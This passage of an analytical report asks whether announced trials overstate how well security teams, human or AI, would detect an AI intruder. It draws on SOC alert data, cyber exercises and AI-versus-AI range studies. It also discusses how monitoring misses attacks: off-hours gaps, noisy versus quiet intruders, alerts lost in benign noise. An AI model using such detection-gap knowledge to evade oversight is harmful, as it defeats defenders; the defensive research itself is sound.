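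This counts against the idea that telling experts to expect something makes them better at recognising it. It is weaker evidence about the effect of announcing an attack, because even the radiologists given the lowest number were told to expect an abnormality in 30% of the images, whereas a SOC analyst may expect a real attack in far less than 1% of alerts. The experiment also relied on ROC analysis, so it was better suited to detecting a change in skill than a change in willingness to report.

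### Radiologists who did better at work

Other results reverse the expected gap. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur and colleagues asked nine experienced radiologists to read screening mammograms in a laboratory, then compared their recommendations with the ones originally made in the clinic. On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic (P = .035), and they differed less from one another there.

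Boone and colleagues found two more comparisons in which clinicians did better in routine practice. Rutter and Taplin (2000) found that 27 mammogram readers had a higher hit rate in routine practice and were better at clearing healthy women. Meining and colleagues (2002) found the same pattern in two specialists who used ultrasound from inside the body to assess cancers of the gullet and pancreas.

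One likely reason is that laboratory tests leave out information a doctor may have in the clinic, such as the patient's symptoms and earlier test results. Meining and colleagues found that their two specialists did significantly better in the laboratory when they had this information. In mammography, *Screening Mammography* (Soh, Lee and colleagues, 2013) found reasonable agreement between test sets and real clinical reporting for groups of readers, provided that the readers had earlier images. However, Boone and colleagues caution that pooled studies found only a small benefit from clinical information.

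Readers can also make less effort in a laboratory study. Boone and colleagues mention that readers know their answers will not affect patients, and that researchers often ask them to read many cases at unsocial hours. Instructions may also have affected the results of Gur and colleagues, who told readers that the set contained extra abnormal cases but asked them to rate it as if they were screening ordinary patients. Readers who followed that instruction would have tried not to lower their criterion for calling a case abnormal.

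The way researchers choose cases could also favour the clinic. Doctors often learn that a woman has cancer because a radiologist spotted something and called her back. A cancer that the radiologist missed enters the records only if someone finds it later. A study that compares new laboratory readings with the original clinical ones may therefore include too many cancers that the clinic caught.

Evans and colleagues' design avoids most of these problems. Their radiologists saw the same images in both settings, including any earlier mammograms. Both sets of readings were new, so neither had determined which cancers the researchers knew about. Their experiment is therefore the better guide to how experts perform when they have the same information but different expectations. The studies in which experts did better in the clinic show how much worse they can perform when a test takes them away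 from their usual surroundings.

Defenders in a trial on an unfamiliar cyber range are forewarned of an attack but lack the knowledge they have of their own network. These two effects could cancel out, leaving their detection rate close to that of a routine SOC by coincidence.

Readers differed more from one another in the laboratory than in their normal work. If defenders also differ more in a trial than in their normal jobs, a result based on five people may depend heavily on which five took part.

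### Declared samples and disguised ones

Laboratories that test urine for drugs have long faced a similar problem. An outside body checks them by sending samples whose contents it knows. The Los Angeles Times (1986) explained that in open testing the laboratory knows a sample is a test but not which drug it contains, while in blind testing it isn't told that it is being tested. At that time, laboratories in two voluntary US programmes scored about 90% to 95% on open tests.

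In the late 1970s, the US Center for Disease Control compared how laboratories performed on declared and disguised tests. Most performed acceptably when it mailed them declared test samples, but many performed poorly when they received identical samples disguised as specimens from patients.

This is close to the ideal design for measuring the effect of notice, because the samples were the same and the laboratories analyzed them on their own premises with their own equipment. Rarity is unlikely to explain much of the difference, since a chemical analysis either shows a drug or does not, although borderline results still need interpretation. More likely, the laboratories took extra care with the declared samples, perhaps by running them twice or giving them to the most experienced chemist. A SOC that knows the date of a trial can likewise put its best analysts on shift.

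Disguised samples also test more than the individual analyst. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center plants invented cases among the real ones in its toxicology, firearms, fingerprint and other sections. To make the invented cases look genuine, staff first studied how real evidence arrives and moves through the building. The programme tests the laboratory's whole quality management system and runs alongside the declared tests that the centre needs for accreditation. In a SOC, a declared test could similarly miss a communication failure between two people, such as an alert that the night shift never handed over.

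### Hand washing in sight of an auditor

Srigley, Furness and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, measured how being observed changed how often people in a hospital cleaned their hands. The Hawthorne effect is a change in behaviour that comes from knowing one is being observed. Cleaning one's hands takes no special skill, so a change in how often people do it under observation reflects almost entirely a change in effort.

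The abstract of *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* describes an electronic system that recorded every use of soap and alcohol rub in two hospital units for eight months. The researchers could compare these records with the locations of hand hygiene auditors. Staff cleaned their hands about three times as often in hallways where they could see an auditor as in hallways where they could not. The increase came after the auditors arrived, so it is unlikely that they had merely chosen busy places.

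The difference was smaller in an intensive care unit in São Paulo. In *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, an electronic system recorded staff cleaning their hands on 70.6% of the occasions that called for it while a human observer was also counting, and on 40.3% with no observer present. The unobserved figure covers day and night, so if observers came mainly during the day, some of the difference may reflect how staff behave at night.

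Staff are also good at discovering inspections that are meant to be secret. Interviewees in *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation* described nurses who spotted an auditor and warned colleagues to wash their hands. At hospitals that used students as auditors, staff worked out what the students were doing after about a month. A comparison between open and secret observation will therefore understate the difference if staff learn about the secret observers.

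The extra effort may not last. Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski (2020), in *Out of sight, out of mind*, found that the effect on hospital wards lasted only a limited time and varied with time and the auditor's location. Defenders may likewise return to their usual habits if they expect an attack sometime in a three-month period, but probably not if they expect one this week.

These results matter most for the parts of a SOC's work that need persistence more than insight. An analyst usually knows how to open another log or phone an employee about an odd sign-in. If people skip such simple steps when nobody is checking, the effect on detection could be large. But the threefold difference in hand cleaning can't be used to estimate that effect, because an extra check adds far less to detection when the analyst has already made several.

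### Teams, tools and time in a SOC

None of these experiments tested SOC analysts at work. The radiologists are the closest comparison because they are trained experts who decide whether ambiguous evidence deserves a further look. But each radiologist judged a single case alone, whereas detecting an intruder may involve several analysts over several days.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to counter the prevalence effect in the laboratory. Having two people search together did not improve the detection of rare targets, and neither did forcing people to respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also raised false alarms. A second searcher would help if the two people's misses were independent. For example, if two radiologists each missed 30% of cancers in routine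 work and 12% in a test, together they would miss 9% and about 1%, and the gap between routine work and the test would shrink from 18 points to about 8. But colleagues share the belief that attacks are rare, so their misses may not be independent.

Many SOCs pass suspicious alerts from a first analyst to a more experienced one. A much higher share of the alerts that reach the second analyst are real attacks, so the second analyst has less reason to be sceptical. If, for example, the first analyst passes on 88% of attacks in a trial and 70% in routine work, and the second recognises 95% of those in either setting, the team catches about 84% of attacks in the trial and 67% in routine work. Almost the whole gap remains, because the second analyst never sees the attacks that the first one dismissed.

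Detection software does not necessarily remove the problem either. Software had marked suspicious areas on the mammograms in Evans and colleagues' experiment, but the radiologists still missed 30% of the cancers in routine work. *The message matters* found that when cancers are rare, changing the recommendations this kind of software gives affected how many cancers people detected. The wording of an alert might similarly affect whether an analyst investigates it. If a trial uses different detection software from the organisation's own, the results will reflect the difference in software as well as the defenders' expectations.

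Time probably makes the largest difference. A mammogram does not change while the radiologist considers it, but a later alert can make an analyst reconsider an earlier one that seemed harmless. The 18-point gap is therefore more relevant to an AI intruder that finishes within an hour than to one that stays for weeks.

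## What studies of working security operations centres show

To estimate how much a trial overstates detection, we would need to know what share of real attacks SOC staff catch on ordinary days. Researchers do not appear to have measured that share directly, because nobody knows how many intruders a SOC never noticed. They have measured some conditions that could lower it, including the number of alerts and how tired staff are. Alert counts are fairly reliable because they come from computer records. Most evidence about tiredness comes from staff's own reports, and the claim that tiredness makes them miss attacks is largely an assumption.

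### Four years of alerts at a research centre

The most detailed measurements come from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois, where a SOC of nine people protects thousands of servers and more than 17,000 users. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115.6 million alerts raised by NCSA's network monitoring tool, Zeek, between 2018 and 2022, and compared them with the SOC's reports on the 11 successful attacks in that period.

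Zeek raised about 135,000 alerts a day up to August 2020. From December 2020 it raised about 25,000 a day, after a wave of automated scanning had passed and the SOC had tuned its rules. About 49% of the alerts in this later period were benign triggers, meaning that the tool had correctly matched a rule but the activity had a legitimate explanation. Outside companies testing the network with the SOC caused 2.7 million of these. Another 27% of the alerts came from failed attacks, and the researchers could not explain 24%. 1,114 alerts, or about 1 in 13,000, belonged to a successful attack.

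Even that figure overstates how often the analysts met a real intrusion, because a single attack caused 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. Only three successful attacks are known from the 578 days, or about one every six months. The chance of one starting in a randomly chosen five-day period was below 3%, whereas defenders in a five-day announced trial can be almost certain of an attack. The NCSA analysts knew that people were constantly trying to break in, but they rarely saw anyone succeed.

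An automatic system blocked the source of 45% of the later alerts, which left about 13,800 a day. If all nine staff had done nothing but read alerts for eight hours every day, they would have had 19 seconds for each. They can't have examined every one, and many didn't need examining, since about 4,400 alerts a day were only notices of logging problems.

The SOC nevertheless found several attacks whose alerts were only a small share of that day's total. It discovered all five of these through Zeek:

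| Successful attack | Alerts it raised | All alerts that day |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised account used for scanning | 22 | 163,878 |
| Previously unknown software flaw, then scanning | 18 | 124,154 |
| Open port used to flood another target with traffic | 12 | 17,946 |
| Database account without a password, then scanning | 1,101 | 17,839 |
| Internal account used to mine cryptocurrency | 1 | 24,921 |

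The last attack raised one alert among nearly 25,000. The SOC had written a rule specifically for cryptocurrency mining after Zeek failed to detect an earlier case. An alert from such a narrow rule can evidently stand out however many others arrive that day, so the total number of alerts is a poor guide to how many attacks analysts will miss. Harmless alerts that resemble those from an attack probably matter more, and a trial that omits them will be too easy even if it includes thousands of others.

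### Attacks that nobody had a chance to dismiss

Four of the 11 attacks (36%) raised no relevant network alert. With so few attacks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 69%. Users noticed two of the four, and the SOC learned of the remaining two from other parties or tools, such as a mailing list for network administrators.

These intruders did little that shows up in network traffic. Some stole a small amount of data, and one sent a few phishing emails. There were no alerts, so expecting an attack would not have made analysts more likely to believe an alert. Defenders warned of an attack could still have found the intruders by searching other logs, if those logs held enough evidence.

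The records can't show how often analysts dismissed an alert about a real intruder. If nobody found that intruder later, the SOC wrote no report, and the alert is among the 24% that the researchers could not explain. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this group may include attacks the SOC missed.

The same problem affects statistics on dwell time, the time an intruder is inside a network before being discovered. The NCSA team discovered 66% of attacks on the day they began, but this figure excludes any intruders the team never discovered. The team could also establish a starting time for only 123 of the 227 successful attacks in its records since 2002, and those may have been the more obvious ones.

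The clearest evidence that human attention matters comes from when the SOC discovered attacks. More attacks started outside working hours than during them, but the SOC discovered most attacks during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 in the morning. Discoveries were most common on Mondays and least common on Sundays. The most likely explanation is that more people were there to look at alerts, since an alert is no more suspicious on a Monday morning than at any other time. Some of the pattern may come from ordinary users, who also tend to notice problems when they are at work.

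In the attack with 1,101 alerts, an intruder got into a server at 3:42 one morning in November 2021 through a database account with no password. The break-in raised no alert, but two minutes later the server started scanning hundreds of outside machines, and the scanning triggered alerts. An analyst recognised the attack and cut off the server at 7:11, nearly three and a half hours after the first alert. The SOC operates around the clock, but with fewer people at night. The response would probably have come much sooner in a trial held during office hours with the whole team waiting. An AI intruder that needed only an hour would have finished long before this analyst acted.

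NCSA's network is unusual to defend because parts of it are deliberately open to researchers around the world, so a sign-in from an unfamiliar country is weaker evidence of an attack there than it would be at a bank. The data also exclude alerts from EDR and other software on individual machines, which might have caught some of the four attacks that Zeek missed. One of the researchers works with the SOC, which helped the researchers interpret the alerts but made their view of the SOC's performance less independent.

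### What analysts call a false alarm

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 SOC staff online and interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs, five of them in the UK. In the survey, 14 people agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming, and four did not.

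The 99% in the title is an estimate by one lead analyst, who added that the team still had to look at every alarm. One survey respondent considered 1 in 100 investigated alerts a real threat, while another counted 50 in 200 as legitimate. Both shares are far higher than NCSA's 1 in 13,000, probably because they cover only the alerts that analysts chose to investigate, and because respondents may have counted failed attacks as real. If between 1% and 25% of the alerts an analyst opens are real attacks, rarity should affect that analyst's judgement much less than the raw counts suggest. The earlier decision about which alerts to open would then be more vulnerable to the effect of rarity.

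Most of the alarms behind the 99% estimate were benign triggers. One SOC had a customer that sold a folding table whose name resembled a database command. Every sale set off an alarm for a common attack on databases, and the SOC could not switch the alarm off because real attacks would trigger it too. An analyst who had dismissed that alarm a hundred times could easily dismiss one caused by a real attack.

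Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) seem to contradict this in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*. Of the eight analysts and ten managers they interviewed, 15 said that false positives were not a major issue. (The paper's introduction says that none of the 18 considered them a major issue, but its detailed results support the figure of 15.) The interviewees corrected the rules behind false alerts as they came across them, and several were confident that they did this well. Analysts may also not count a benign trigger as a false positive, because the tool has worked as intended. Alahmadi and colleagues investigated the contradiction and found that people used the term "false positive" in different ways.

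Correcting the rules is also risky. One manager told Kokulu and colleagues that he or she could eliminate every false positive, but would then miss some real attacks. Adjusting the tools this way reduces the strain on analysts, but however alert they are, they won't detect the attacks that the tools no longer flag.

The most common complaint in these interviews was that staff could not see the whole network. About 71% of the analysts and 60% of the managers who discussed the subject raised it. Other departments connected devices without telling them, and one outsourced SOC received alerts from customers' devices that it had never agreed to monitor. In the Oxford interviews, one team spent time investigating a surge of unusual traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool, which the networking staff at the next desks did not know about either. Trial organisers can give defenders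 a complete map of a small network, which would remove an obstacle that many SOCs face every day.

Some features of routine work encourage people to report more. Analysts at outsourced SOCs told Alahmadi and colleagues that they passed on anything suspicious because they feared fines or looking incompetent. In signal detection terms, their criterion for reporting is already low, so announcing an attack may not lower it much further. But the customer then has to decide which reports to believe, and the analysts usually can't disconnect a machine themselves. An outsourced SOC could therefore do as well in routine work as in a trial if scored only on its reports, but much worse if scored on intruders expelled.

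There is less evidence on how quickly SOCs respond. One manager in the study by Kokulu and colleagues had targets for dealing with attacks that ranged from 30 minutes for the most serious to 48 hours for the least serious, and said the SOC met them 87% of the time. Another said the team would respond faster if it were fully staffed. These are the managers' own accounts, and slow or badly run SOCs may have been less willing to take part. Kokulu and colleagues invited 57 people to get 18 interviews, while Alahmadi and colleagues found participants through the university's existing contacts among senior staff.

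### Does fatigue cause missed attacks?

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention to alerts that comes from handling many that prove harmless. Tariq and colleagues reviewed research on it in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2025. Alert fatigue is related to burnout but distinct from it, because an analyst can stop taking one type of alert seriously without being exhausted, or be exhausted for reasons unrelated to alerts.

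Sundaramurthy, Bardas and colleagues studied burnout by observing a company's SOC for six months, then checked their explanation against notes from a university SOC (*A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout*, 2015). The study was part of a wider project in which students observed two corporate SOCs and one university SOC, according to *A Tale of Three Security Operation Centers*. Long observation can reveal things that people leave out of interviews, especially in a job where staff write down little of what they know.

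They attributed burnout mainly to management. In one of the cycles they described, managers do not trust inexperienced analysts with demanding work, so the analysts never develop the skills that would earn them that trust. Reducing the number of alerts would not fix this. They mentioned that burnt-out analysts make poor judgements, but only as background. Their fieldwork examined why people burn out, and two SOCs would in any case be too few to estimate how many attacks burnt-out analysts miss.

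The usual example of a missed alert is the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the US retailer Target. A new $1.6 million malware detection tool raised an alarm, which Target's security team in Bangalore passed to the main team in Minneapolis. The main team took no action. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but staff had turned that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the main team may have been sceptical of the alarm, while Kokulu and colleagues say the reasons are unknown. The case shows that people can fail to act on a correct warning about a serious attack, but it doesn't show that the team was tired of alerts.

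A field experiment came closer to measuring analysts' judgement. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 employees of a SOC real alarms from their own workplace and asked whether each one indicated a security problem. The employees answered correctly in 83% of cases but could hardly ever justify their answers correctly. This suggests that they relied on familiarity with their network, which defenders on an unfamiliar cyber range would lack.

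The 83% combines correct decisions about real problems with correct decisions about harmless alarms, so it is not a detection rate. Where only 1% of alarms are real, an analyst could score 99% by dismissing all of them. The participants also knew they were being tested, and the researchers made sure they looked at each alarm, so the conditions were closer to an announced trial than to routine work. Hiding the same alarms in the ordinary queue, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms, would show how much of that accuracy remains during a normal shift.

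### Surveys that security companies pay for

Widely quoted figures for ignored alerts come mostly from industry surveys, and they disagree. Anton Chuvakin, a security specialist at Google, collected several and called much of the data "befuddling, conflicting and useless". In one survey he lists in *Anton's Alert Fatigue*, SOC teams receive an average of 3,832 alerts a day and ignore 62% of them. Axur's *What is alert fatigue in cybersecurity* cites a 2020 study by the research firm Forrester, which found 11,000 alerts a day with 28% never addressed, and a 2021 survey by the firm IDC, in which analysts ignored between 23% and 30%.

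If analysts ignored alerts at random, they would ignore all three alerts set off by an intruder about 2% of the time if they ignored 28% of alerts overall, and about 24% of the time if they ignored 62%. But analysts have good reasons to ignore some alerts, such as those that report a logging failure or repeat an earlier alert, and they presumably start with the ones that look most serious. The share of attacks they ignore could therefore be much smaller than the share of alerts, or larger for an intruder whose actions produce only low-priority alerts.

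On other questions, respondents may not know the answer. According to another survey on Chuvakin's list, 55% of security teams miss critical alerts, often daily or weekly. A team can report only the missed alerts it later discovered, and "critical" may be the software's label for an alert, whether or not there was an attack. Security Magazine (2020) reported a survey of 295 people in which 82% of SOCs were confident that they could detect threats, but only 22% of front-line staff tracked how long detection took. The survey also found that 40% of organisations struggled with staff shortages. Shortages are easier to report, but the figure doesn't establish how many people a SOC needs.

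Security vendors pay for much of this research. Devo, which sells security software, surveyed 200 professionals for a report promoting the "alertless SOC", and 84% said that their analysts unknowingly investigated the same incidents several times a month (Williams, 2025, *SOC analysts face alert overload, duplicate effort, survey finds*). Vectra, which sells threat detection tools, found that security staff blamed false alarms from their existing tools for burnout and missed threats (Dark Reading, *SOC Teams*). These complaints may well be true, but each company had an interest in asking about the problem its product is meant to solve.

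The SANS Institute, a training organisation, runs a survey with the broader purpose of describing how SOCs are set up and run. Its 2019 edition, *Common and Best Practices for Security Operations Centers* (Crowley and Pescatore, 2019), still had eight sponsors from the security industry. Surveys of SOC staff also leave out organisations that have no SOC. A trial with attentive human defenders would overstate detection at those organisations far more than these figures about ignored alerts could suggest.

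### Software that reads the alerts first

If software takes over triage, human analysts' state of mind matters less. AI models can now summarise an alert, gather the related logs and recommend whether to investigate. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reviewed 119 publications on screening alerts with AI, 87 of them in depth, and found persistent gaps in the research. Good results on a collection of old alerts would not show how many intruders a working SOC catches with such a tool. Yang and colleagues warn that public alert collections usually contain a much higher proportion of attacks than real networks do, and do not separate successful attacks from failed attacks and benign triggers.

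NCSA's automatic blocking is one of the few measured examples of software relieving analysts in a working SOC, although it uses fixed rules rather than AI. It handled 6.5 million alerts in 578 days. About two-fifths of these were benign triggers, and the most persistent "attacker" was an undocumented scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking system. Such mistakes do limited harm because they only block connections that should have been allowed. But if an AI that closes alerts wrongly decides that one is harmless, the intruder carries on and no person sees the warning.

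AI triage could therefore narrow the vigilance gap without improving detection much. In an invented example, analysts catch 85% of attacks in a trial and 50% in routine work, a gap of 35 points. The SOC then installs an AI filter that passes on 90% of attacks and removes most harmless alerts. With a shorter queue, routine analysts catch 80% of the attacks that reach them, while forewarned analysts in a trial still catch 85%. Overall detection becomes about 77% in a trial and 72% in routine work, a gap of less than 5 points.

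If the filter passes on only 60% of unfamiliar attacks, detection falls to 51% in a trial and 48% in routine work. The gap between the two is even smaller, but only because most of the misses now happen before any human is involved. These misses may also be harder to correct, because a new shift might question a tired colleague's decision, whereas a filter with the same settings is likely to make the same mistake each time the intruder repeats the action.

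A trial that used human defenders without the filter would still give a detection rate of 85% for this attack, 37 points above the routine rate. To avoid this, testers would have to run the organisation's own filter at its everyday settings and know what it is allowed to do by itself. Only two of the 20 respondents to Alahmadi and colleagues' 2022 survey used machine-learning tools, and interviewees gave false alarms and a lack of official approval as reasons for avoiding them. Adoption has probably grown since then, but where a SOC uses AI only for advice, an analyst still has to read it and decide whether to believe it.

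## Announced exercises and AI trials with defenders present

The nine people in NCSA's SOC dealt with a successful attack about once every six months. In a large announced exercise, attacks come every few minutes, and defenders have had days or weeks to prepare. Trials of AI intruders have used parts of this format, often with software or AI agents as the defenders.

### Two days at Locked Shields

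The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn has organised the annual exercise Locked Shields since 2010. According to CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026), the 2026 exercise had more than 4,000 defenders from 41 nations, in 16 teams. Each team played a rapid reaction force helping a fictional ally. For two days, the teams defended simulated power grids, 5G networks, satellite links and military systems against about 8,000 attacks.

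If that figure is the total for all teams and each got an equal share, a team faced about 500 attacks, or one every two minutes over two eight-hour days. The average team had about 250 people. The 500 attacks can't be compared directly with the successful attacks at NCSA, because some of them presumably failed, and NCSA also faces failed attacks every day. But defenders in an exercise like this can be sure that skilled people are attacking them and have a way in. Seker (2019) explains in *The Concept of Cyber Defence Exercises (CDX)* that the red team may use weaknesses that exist by design in the defenders' systems.

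The defenders also had time to prepare. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026) lists a training and familiarisation phase from 13 to 21 April and the live exercise on 22 and 23 April. According to the University of Tartu, an official preliminary run with 16 teams came first. The leader of the university's joint team with the Estonian Defence League attributed the team's strength in recent years to thorough preparation. Seker, who worked at CCDCOE, says organisers of such exercises brief the blue teams in webinars and let them bring their own tools.

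Other exercises allow much less preparation. *Cyber-Physical War Gaming* (2017) sets out a design in which defenders, but not attackers, receive an information package one to two weeks ahead. The defenders then have two hours to install their tools before 21 hours of defence. Forewarning can therefore mean anything from knowing the date to having rehearsed on a similar network, so a trial report that states only that defenders were forewarned omits much of what could have affected the result.

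A Locked Shields team also differs from a SOC in its membership. Spain's combined staff from the country's Joint Cyber Command, the armed forces, two police forces, companies and public bodies, according to the Spanish Defence Staff's *Spain ended its participation in Locked Shields 2026 on a positive outcome* (2026). Romania formed a joint team with Ukraine and Moldova. These teams are far larger than most SOCs and probably have more specialists, but many members don't normally work together, and none of them runs the network they are defending.

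The defenders are presumably free of their usual duties during the exercise, although the organisers give them some substitute tasks. Seker describes organisers who play careless employees, opening malicious files and asking the blue team for technical help, which it has to provide within a limited time. *Timely Feedback in Unstructured Cybersecurity Exercises* (2017) describes a smaller exercise modelled on Locked Shields, in which teams of four had to deal with requests from journalists, the police and a coordinator who wanted situation reports. In 2026 the Locked Shields teams also had to solve legal and communications problems.

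Defenders in an exercise can therefore be very busy. But adding tasks recreates the time pressure of routine work without making attacks rare. All their work is still part of the exercise, and when a simulated employee complains that a computer is behaving strangely, an attack is a likely explanation. In a working SOC, the same complaint usually has a harmless cause.

Locked Shields scores are a poor measure of detection. Spain's team finished mid-table, but that doesn't show how much it detected, because a team can lose points for attacks it detected but failed to stop, and can do well by closing a weakness before anyone attacks it. The teams are also tested on law, communications and forensics. CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025) describes scoring as a way to measure and motivate performance, with better defence across borders as the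 ultimate goal. Fitting years' worth of attacks into two days makes sense for that purpose.

### An AI intruder on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professional penetration testers search for weaknesses in a large research university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. The researchers gave the same task to six existing AI agents and to ARTEMIS, their own system, in which one AI agent directs several others. The better of the two ARTEMIS versions reported 11 weaknesses, 9 of them real, and placed second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals.

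In some ways this resembled an ordinary working day. Real people were using the network, and the university required EDR, intrusion detection and central logging on its moderate-risk and high-risk systems. The IT staff also knew their own network, an advantage that defenders on a cyber range lack.

However, the IT staff knew about the test and did not try to stop it. While the AI agents worked, a researcher watched them and a member of the IT department watched the network's logs for problems. When the university's defences flagged an action that they would normally have stopped, the IT team approved it by hand. Lin and colleagues list this lack of authentic defensive conditions among the study's limitations.

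The approvals show that the university's defences noticed some of the testers' activity. Lin and colleagues scored the participants on the weaknesses they found, so the trial doesn't measure how much of ARTEMIS's work the university would have prevented. If the staff had blocked the first flagged action and looked for whoever was behind it, ARTEMIS might have found far fewer than nine weaknesses.

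A full list of the flagged actions could set an upper limit on routine detection through alerts, because tools that did not flag an action during the test would not flag it on an ordinary day at the same settings. The list would not give a routine detection rate, because staff who know that a test is under way can attribute a suspicious scan to it at once. On an ordinary day, they would first have to notice the alert and work out whether a student, a researcher or an intruder was responsible.

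The testers also had little reason to be quiet. Lin and colleagues asked the professionals to work as they would for a client, and all of them began by scanning the network. ARTEMIS scanned it too, and ran up to eight agents at once. The researchers scored ten hours of work, whereas most penetration tests last one to two weeks. Even if the IT staff had defended the network and caught every participant, this would have been weak evidence that they could catch an intruder trying to avoid attention.

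### AI defenders with a half-hour head start

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, AI agents defended simulated networks against an AI attacker, Claude Opus 4.6. The attacker received little more than an entry point, while the defender had a complete description of the network, administrator passwords for every machine and access to the monitoring tools. On the two most realistic networks, the defender also started 30 minutes before the attacker.

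One of these networks represented a company and had about 20 machines. The other represented a healthcare provider and a government agency and had about 15. The researchers ran each attack without a defender, then against Opus 4.6, and then against alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers.

| Network | Defender | Time until first detection | Machines compromised |
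|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | – | 11 |
| Company | Opus 4.6 | about 2 hours | 6 |
| Company | alias2-mini | about 20 minutes | 11 |
| Two organisations | None | – | 16 |
| Two organisations | Opus 4.6 | 32 minutes | 0 |
| Two organisations | alias2-mini | never | 0 |

The defenders detected the attacker in three of four runs. Even if the four runs had been repeats of one experiment, which they were not, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would be about 19% to 99%.

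Detection had little to do with the outcome. On the company network, alias2-mini noticed the attacker about six times sooner than Opus 4.6 did, based on rounded times, but it left default passwords in place and after four hours locked itself out of its own machine. The attacker compromised as many machines as it had with no defender. On the other network, alias2-mini never detected the attacker, yet the attacker compromised nothing, mainly because strong passwords and other protections were already in place. Judging these two runs only by whether the defender noticed the attacker would therefore rank them in the wrong order.

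The undetected attack also shows a limit of advance notice. The defender had a map of the network, the passwords and half an hour to prepare, but it monitored the internal network while the attack took place on the outer part, where the mail servers were. Human defenders who know the date of an attack but not its target could make the same mistake.

Opus 4.6 used its half-hour head start on the two-organisation network to add 17 firewall rules and replace an expired certificate, which restored a monitoring tool. The authors regard the half hour as critical to its success, but the benefit came from preparation rather than alertness. In routine work, an expired certificate can go unnoticed for a long time, and a trial that lets defenders inspect their tools first will not show how many attacks the organisation would miss before someone replaced it.

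The researchers tried several ways of placing defenders on two simpler networks, of 6 and 30 machines. An agent protecting only one machine made a modest difference at best. When AI defenders controlled every machine, the attacker achieved none of its goals within the hour allowed, compared with all 6 on the small network and 20 of 30 on the large one when nobody was defending. But on the large network the defenders did this by blocking so many connections that every server became unreachable, which would be a serious outage in a real company. The exercise rules Seker describes forbid blue teams from cutting off the simulated employees' services, so those teams could not use this defence.

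There was probably not much harmless activity to confuse the defenders either. In one run, no user responded to any of the attacker's 21 phishing emails, which suggests that the range had few or no simulated employees. The attacker was also noisy, although the researchers had told it to be stealthy. In the run that Opus 4.6 won, it set off 4,157 alerts in the 32 minutes before detection. The researchers conclude that their evaluation probably overestimates how well defenders detect attacks.

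An AI defender's performance could fall over a year of routine work, even though it does not get bored and an organisation could in principle run the same agent with the same instructions throughout. On most days it would find only harmless activity, and its owner might tell it to raise fewer alarms or check the logs less often to save money. It would also have to leave the servers running. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* shows that an AI agent can often recognise a noisy attack on a quiet network, but it does not show what the same agent would do after three months of false alarms.

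### Commercial software that changes between attacks

Prinos and Brush argue in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) that simulations and free defensive tools miss much of how defence works in real companies, because the leading EDR products now make some decisions by themselves. They tested one such product, Microsoft Defender XDR, on a network of eight machines. The attacker was NodeZero, an automated penetration testing tool made by Horizon3.ai, which employs both authors. Between attacks, AI agents chose which of the product's defensive settings to turn on. No analysts read the alerts, and no employees used the machines.

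In the first and last attack of each experiment, the software detected 86% to 100% of the attacker's recorded actions and prevented 0% to 15%. In the stolen-password example from the start, this would give the SOC plenty of evidence but leave people to do most of the work of stopping the intruder. The trial cannot show whether they would have stopped the intruder. Its 20 attacks generated about 207,000 alerts, or roughly 10,000 each, and an analyst would have had to find the important ones.

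Some of those alerts had little to do with the attack. One rule, meant to catch the theft of passwords from a computer's memory, fired 55 times in tests where the attacker made 370 such attempts, but normal Windows processes caused most of those alerts. The software also combines repeated events into one report, so it may have caught some attempts that do not appear in its logs. Prinos and Brush recommend checking the defender's records against the attacker's, because otherwise a false alarm that happens during an attack could count as a detection.

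The rules that the defending AI agents chose accounted for less than 2% of blocked actions. The product's automatic response accounted for the rest. Where that response works, it should reduce the vigilance gap.

But the software could also become more reactive after an attack, which resembles heightened vigilance in people. In early tests, alerts left over from one attack raised the risk scores of the machines involved. The automatic response then restricted user accounts and isolated machines during the next attack, and several tests in a row ended almost immediately. Two baseline attacks two days apart, with identical settings, led to 111 and 991 automatic blocks. After the researchers began to clear old alerts thoroughly between experiments, the next two baselines had 2 and 71. The leftover alerts may not explain the whole difference, because vendors also update such products continuously.

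In signal detection terms, recent attacks had lowered the software's criterion. Repeated trials on the same network may therefore overstate how strongly the product would react to the first serious intrusion in months. Testers can correct for this by clearing the alerts, but human defenders would still remember the last attack. Starting with no alerts may also be unrealistic, since failed attacks and harmless oddities leave alerts behind in any working organisation.

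### Reasons a trial could understate detection

None of these three trials measured how many attacks human analysts detect. In trials that do use people, forewarning is only one difference from routine work, and some of the others make detection harder.

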